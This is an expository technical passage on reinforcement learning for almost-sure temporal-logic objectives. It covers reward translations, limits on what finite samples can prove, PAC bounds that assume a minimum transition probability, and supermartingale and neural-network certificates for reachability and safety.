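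## What rewards, samples and certificates can establish about probability one

A shield needs a list of the possible transitions, but an agent that learns from scratch has only rewards and the outcomes of the moves it has tried. A designer can choose the rewards so that the best strategy wins with probability one whenever some strategy does. But no finite sample can prove that a strategy wins with probability one, unless the designer already knows something about the transition probabilities.

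### Turning a specification into a reward

If a robot must visit its charger infinitely often, giving it a reward of 1 per visit can favour the wrong strategy, because the objective doesn't depend on how frequent the visits are. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a strategy that is certain to make progress every ten steps with one that has a 0.5 probability of making progress at every step and a 0.5 probability of never making any. The expected long-run average rewards are 0.1 and 0.5, so maximising the average reward selects the second strategy, even though it fails with probability 0.5.

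Hahn and colleagues instead reward the agent at most once per run. They translate the specification into a Büchi automaton, a small machine that follows the play and marks some steps as accepting. The play satisfies the specification if it has infinitely many accepting steps. They pair each state of the MDP with a state of the automaton, as the warehouse shield did with its cold-store count. At each accepting step, the run ends with probability $1-\zeta$, and if it ends, the agent receives a reward of 1. As in the earlier reduction from Büchi to reachability objectives, a play with infinitely many accepting steps earns this reward with probability 1, while a play with only a few probably doesn't earn it.

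For some specifications, the automaton has to guess. If the robot must eventually stay in room A forever or in room B forever, no finite part of the play shows that the final stay has begun. In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) let the agent make the guess, using extra moves that declare which room it will stay in. An agent that declares A and then leaves it gets no more accepting steps in that run, but it can guess again in the next one.

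The parameter $\zeta$ has to be close enough to 1, and how close depends on the transition probabilities. Suppose the robot has an old charger that breaks with probability $q$ on each visit and leaves the robot stranded. It can also set out for a new charger that never breaks. It gets there with probability 0.9 and is otherwise stranded on the way. The old charger satisfies the objective with probability 0, because it eventually breaks. But a robot that uses it receives the payout with probability

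$$\frac{1-\zeta}{1-\zeta+\zeta q}.$$

With $\zeta=0.99$, this is above 0.9 whenever $q$ is below about 0.0011, and the learner then chooses the old charger. If $q$ is one in a million, the learner avoids the old charger only when $\zeta$ exceeds about 0.999991. Hahn and colleagues prove that some threshold always exists. Their bound depends on two quantities that a designer doesn't know without the transition probabilities, namely the gap between the success probabilities of the best strategy and the next best, and how many accepting steps can occur before play settles.

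However, Hahn and colleagues show that any $\zeta$ between 0 and 1 works whenever some strategy satisfies the specification with probability one. For example, if the robot always reached the new charger when it headed there, that strategy would bring the payout with probability 1, and the old charger would bring it with a lower probability for every such $\zeta$.

In practice, the difference may be too small for a learner to detect. With $\zeta=0.99$ and $q=10^{-6}$, the payout probabilities are 1 and 0.9999. One of Hahn and colleagues' test models has two chains of states. The first has accepting steps throughout but ends in a state with no further accepting steps, while the second has none until it ends in permanent success. After 20,000 training runs with a small $\zeta$, the learner assigned equal values to the two chains and mixed them, so it satisfied the objective only half the time.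 It chose the second chain only at higher values of $\zeta$.

Bozkurt and colleagues use discounting instead of ending the run. Each accepting state gives a reward of $1-\lambda_B$ and discounts the future by $\lambda_B$. Every other state gives no reward and discounts by $\lambda$, which must be much closer to 1 than $\lambda_B$ is. As both factors approach 1, the expected payoff of a strategy approaches its probability of satisfying the specification. With $\lambda_B=0.99$, $\lambda=0.99999$ and 100,000 training runs, a simulated robot learned to take a longer, almost surely safe route instead of a shortcut that entered an unsafe cell with probability 0.2. Pairing the grid with the automaton gave 80 states in this task and 940 in a harder one.

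With discounting, the threshold matters even when some strategy wins with probability one, because waiting lowers the payoff, as in the earlier choice between retrying and gambling. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove more generally, in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, that no discounted payoff selects the right strategy for reachability under every choice of transition probabilities, even if rewards can depend on the whole history. A long-run average can do so if the agent earns 1 per step after reaching the target. For the Büchi objective, though, no finite-memory reward rule works with a long-run average in every MDP, since the required visits can be arbitrarily rare. The paper left open whether some reduction to rewards, possibly one that modifies the MDP as the payout does, works for every temporal specification and all transition probabilities.

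A reward can also test exactly whether a strategy wins with probability one. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020), the agent earns 1 at every accepting step until the run ends. The expected total is $1/(1-\zeta)$, or 100 for $\zeta=0.99$, exactly when the strategy satisfies the Büchi objective with probability 1. But a learner can only estimate this total, and no finite number of runs can distinguish exactly 100 from every total just below it.

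### What 3,000 clean trials show

In model A, the only move from the state Wait always leads back to it. In model B, the same move leads to a bad state with probability $\delta$ and otherwise back to Wait, which lowers the probability of staying safe forever from 1 to 0.

If $\delta=0.0001$, then 3,000 draws from model B contain no bad outcome with probability $0.9999^{3000}$, or about 74%. Such a sample looks exactly like one from model A, so someone who concludes from a clean sample that Wait is safe will be wrong in model B 74% of the time. Taking 30,000 draws reduces this to 5%, but if $\delta$ were one in a million, 30,000 draws would still contain no bad outcome 97% of the time. For any fixed sample size, there is a positive $\delta$ small enough that the sample will probably contain no bad outcome.

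Samples can disprove almost-sure safety. A single draw that ends in a bad state shows that the move is unsafe, and enough such draws can show that no strategy is almost surely safe. Samples alone can't prove or disprove almost-sure reachability, because an unseen transition may lead a seemingly successful strategy into a trap or provide an exit from an apparent trap.

The same arithmetic limits what testing can show about a finished agent. An agent with failure rate $r$ has probability $(1-r)^{3000}$ of completing 3,000 independent trials without a failure. This probability is 5% when $r$ is about 0.001, so 3,000 trials without a failure bound the failure rate at about 0.001 with 95% confidence. In general, $n$ such trials give a bound of about $3/n$, so a bound of one in a million takes three million trials, and no finite number of trials gives a bound of 0.

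The bound applies only to the conditions under which the trials were run. If each trial lasts an hour, the bound does not cover failures that take a day to develop. If the agent's task is to reach a goal eventually, a trial that stops before the agent gets there cannot be counted as a success or a failure.

### Why a cleverer learner doesn't help

A learning algorithm can choose which moves to sample, but this doesn't remove the difficulty. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, consider a state with two moves. One leads to the goal with probability $\delta$, the other to a trap with probability $\delta$, and both otherwise return to the same state. Repeating the right move reaches the goal with probability 1, and repeating the wrong one never does. Until some draw leaves the state, the learner can only guess which is which.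 To choose correctly with probability at least $1-\alpha$ whichever move is the right one, it needs at least

$$\frac{\ln(2\alpha)}{\ln(1-\delta)}$$

draws. For $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.001$ this is 1,609, and it grows without bound as $\delta$ approaches 0.

This rules out the standard guarantee in learning theory, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A PAC learner finds a nearly optimal strategy with high probability, after a number of samples that depends on the size of the problem and the required accuracy and confidence, but not on the unknown probabilities. Yang and colleagues prove that a temporal specification allows such a guarantee only if there is a fixed number of steps after which one can always tell whether a play satisfies it. "Stay safe for 100 steps" meets this condition, but "always stay safe" and "eventually reach the goal" don't.

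They also ran existing algorithms, including the methods of Hahn and Bozkurt, on this kind of problem. As they lowered $\delta$ from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal strategy rose steeply. A user who doesn't know $\delta$ can't tell whether a given number of samples is enough.

Alur and colleagues prove the impossibility result for safety using two models in which an agent can stay put or move permanently to another state. In one model, staying is safe and moving eventually leads to failure with probability 1. In the other, the reverse is true. The transition probabilities differ by at most $\delta$, which can be as small as we like, yet a strategy that is safe with probability at least 0.9 in one model is safe with probability at most 0.1 in the other.

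Discounted payoffs allow PAC guarantees because small errors in the probabilities change them only slightly, even at Wait.

### A known lower bound on the probabilities

Three thousand clean draws leave open every value of $\delta$ from 0 to about 0.001. If the designer knows that every possible transition has probability at least $p_{\min}=0.001$, only 0 remains. In general, a transition that exists escapes $n$ draws with probability at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$, so

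$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln(1-p_{\min})}$$

draws are enough to rule it out with error probability $\alpha$. For $p_{\min}=0.001$ and $\alpha=0.05$, this is 2,995.

Finding every transition in a whole model takes more draws per move, because the error probability has to cover the chance of missing any of them. With 1,000 state-move pairs and up to 1,000 successors for each, about 16,800 draws per pair reveal the complete graph with probability at least 95%. The graph algorithms can then decide which states are almost-surely winning.

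Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, use this bound to recognise end components while estimating reachability values in MDPs and turn-based games. On a toy example, their method can begin to narrow the bounds on the value after five draws, while an earlier method with the same assumption needed over a billion steps before its first update.

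They compared two versions of their algorithm on 16 benchmark problems, with 30 minutes for each. Given only $p_{\min}$, the algorithm located the value within an interval of width 0.1 on six problems and made no progress on five. Given the number of successors of each move as well, it narrowed the interval to a width below 0.1 on all 16 and below 0.01 on 15. It can then keep sampling a move until every successor has appeared, and needs no statistical argument to rule out others. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) likewise takes the support of the transitions as an input and learns only the probabilities.

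*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) uses $p_{\min}$ for a different kind of guarantee. With probability 1, its learner produces only optimal strategies after some finite stage. That stage depends on the MDP, so the guarantee doesn't provide a single number of samples that is enough for every MDP.

The main objection to all these methods is that $p_{\min}$ can't be determined from the samples. If a designer assumes 0.001 and a dangerous transition has probability 0.0001, the 2,995 draws miss it 74% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The bound has to come from knowledge of how the system works. Ashok and colleagues give the example of chemical reactions, whose rates usually have known bounds. Any particular number is much harder to justify for a robot among people.

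### Supermartingale certificates

A certificate is a mathematical object that proves a strategy correct and that others can check without repeating the search for it. For almost-sure reachability, the usual certificate is a ranking supermartingale. This is a function $V$ that assigns each state a number of at least 0 and falls in expectation by at least some fixed $\varepsilon>0$ at every step outside the target:

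$$V(s)\ \ge\ \sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,V(s')+\varepsilon .$$

Here $P(s,s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under the strategy.

The earlier walk on the numbers 0, 1, 2, … goes down by one with probability $q$ and otherwise up by one. If $q=0.6$, we can take $V(n)=n$, which falls by $0.6-0.4=0.2$ per step on average. This proves that the walk reaches 0 with probability 1 from every starting point.

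Every step before the target lowers the expected value of $V$ by at least $\varepsilon$, and $V$ is never negative. The expected number of steps is therefore at most $V(s)/\varepsilon$, which is $5n$ for the walk. If play missed the target with positive probability, the expected number of steps would be infinite, so play reaches the target with probability one.

The proof shows that such a certificate also guarantees a finite expected time, which almost-sure reachability does not require. If $q=0.5$, the walk reaches 0 with probability 1, but the expected time is infinite, so no ranking supermartingale exists. In a finite MDP, a strategy that reaches the target with probability 1 from every state always does so in finite expected time. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) shows that a certificate then exists exactly when the strategy reaches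 the target with probability 1 from every state. The expected number of remaining steps is such a certificate, since it falls by exactly 1 per step on average.

A certificate can remain valid even when the probabilities are not known exactly. For the walk, $V(n)=n$ works for every $q$ from 0.55 to 1, because it falls by at least 0.1 per step on average. To check the certificate, it is enough to know that $q$ is in this range. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) deals with MDPs whose transition probabilities depend on parameters. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) covers a wider class of objectives, including safety, Büchi and parity objectives.

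### Neural networks as certificates

If the state consists of continuous quantities such as angles and speeds, nobody can write down $V$ state by state. Researchers such as Žikelić, Chatterjee and Abate therefore use a neural network as $V$. Training alternates between a learner and a verifier:

1. The learner adjusts the network until $V$ falls in expectation at every state in a finite training set.
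2. The verifier checks whether $V$ falls everywhere outside the target.
3. If the verifier finds a state where $V$ doesn't fall, the learner adds it to the training set and tries again. If there is no such state, the network is a certificate.

The verifier has to cover infinitely many states, which it can do by checking a finite grid and requiring a margin. Suppose every state lies within 0.01 of a grid point, and the expected fall in $V$ changes by at most 5 per unit of distance. If the expected fall is more than 0.05 at every grid point, then it is positive everywhere. But the grid grows quickly with the number of dimensions. With 100 points per dimension, it has 10,000 points in two dimensions and a trillion in six.

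The guarantee comes from the verifier's check, so it holds however the learner found the network. If the loop never finds a certificate, the strategy may still be good, because the network may be too small to represent a valid $V$. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes earlier work that trains the strategy and the certificate in the same loop.

### Certificates for a probability below one

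When a strategy can't succeed with probability one, a different kind of certificate can bound its probability of failure. Suppose a nonnegative function $V$ is at most 1 at the start, is at least $\beta$ at every unsafe state, and never rises in expectation before play reaches the goal. Then $V$ reaches $\beta$ with probability at most $1/\beta$, so the strategy avoids the unsafe states with probability at least $1-1/\beta$.

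In the walk with $q=0.6$, let 0 be the goal and 20 the only unsafe state. The expected value of $1.5^n$ stays the same at each step. Since $1.5^n$ is $1.5^{19}$, or about 2,217, times as large at 20 as at 1, a walk that starts at 1 reaches 20 before 0 with probability at most 0.00045. The true probability is about 0.00015. The ranking function $V(n)=n$ shows that, with probability one, the walk doesn't stay between 0 and 20 forever, so it reaches the goal safely with probability at least 0.9995.

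No finite $\beta$ proves safety with probability one in this way. To prove it, a designer needs a set of states that play can't leave, such as the safe region that a shield enforces.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains neural networks as such certificates for continuous-time systems with random disturbances. The designer chooses the required probability of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state. Existing neural controllers often can't meet a high requirement, and designers then have to retrain them and try again without clear guidance on what to improve.

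### Certificates from samples

Akshay and colleagues report that the work on neural certificates assumes a known model, and prove that samples alone can't replace that model. In their example, play moves from one state to the target with a tiny probability and otherwise stays in that state. Until a sample contains that transition, the state looks like a trap, for which no certificate exists. Checking a proposed certificate is no easier, because the expected fall in $V$ depends on the same unseen transition.

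If a bound $p_{\min}$ is known, their method estimates the transition probabilities and takes $V$ to be the expected number of remaining steps in the estimated model. This $V$ is a valid certificate for the real system if the total error in the probabilities is below $1/B$, where $B$ is the largest value of $V$. For example, if $p_{\min}=0.1$ and the farthest state is ten steps from the target, their worst-case bound requires a total error below about $10^{-14}$. The number of samples the method needs grows exponentially with the distance to the target, and they leave open whether this is necessary.

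Their experiments suggest that the condition is stricter than it needs to be. On seven small MDPs, they computed a certificate in one model and tested it in another with slightly different probabilities. The certificate stayed valid in all seven, although three violated the condition. In the largest, with 100 states, $B$ was about 10,667 and the total error was 0.01, roughly 100 times the permitted amount, but $V$ still fell by at least 0.958 per step.

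If the designer can take draws from every state, a coarser certificate works without accurate probabilities. Let $D$ be the largest distance of any state from the target, counted in transitions. Define $V(s)$ as the expected time to reach the target from $s$ in a hypothetical worst case, where each step brings play one transition closer with probability exactly $p_{\min}$ and otherwise sends it back to distance $D$. The real system does at least as well at every step, so $V$ falls by at least 1 per step on average, whatever the true probabilities are. Computing $V$ requires only the graph and $p_{\min}$. With 100 states and $p_{\min}=0.1$, 94 draws from each state are enough to find the whole graph with 95% confidence.
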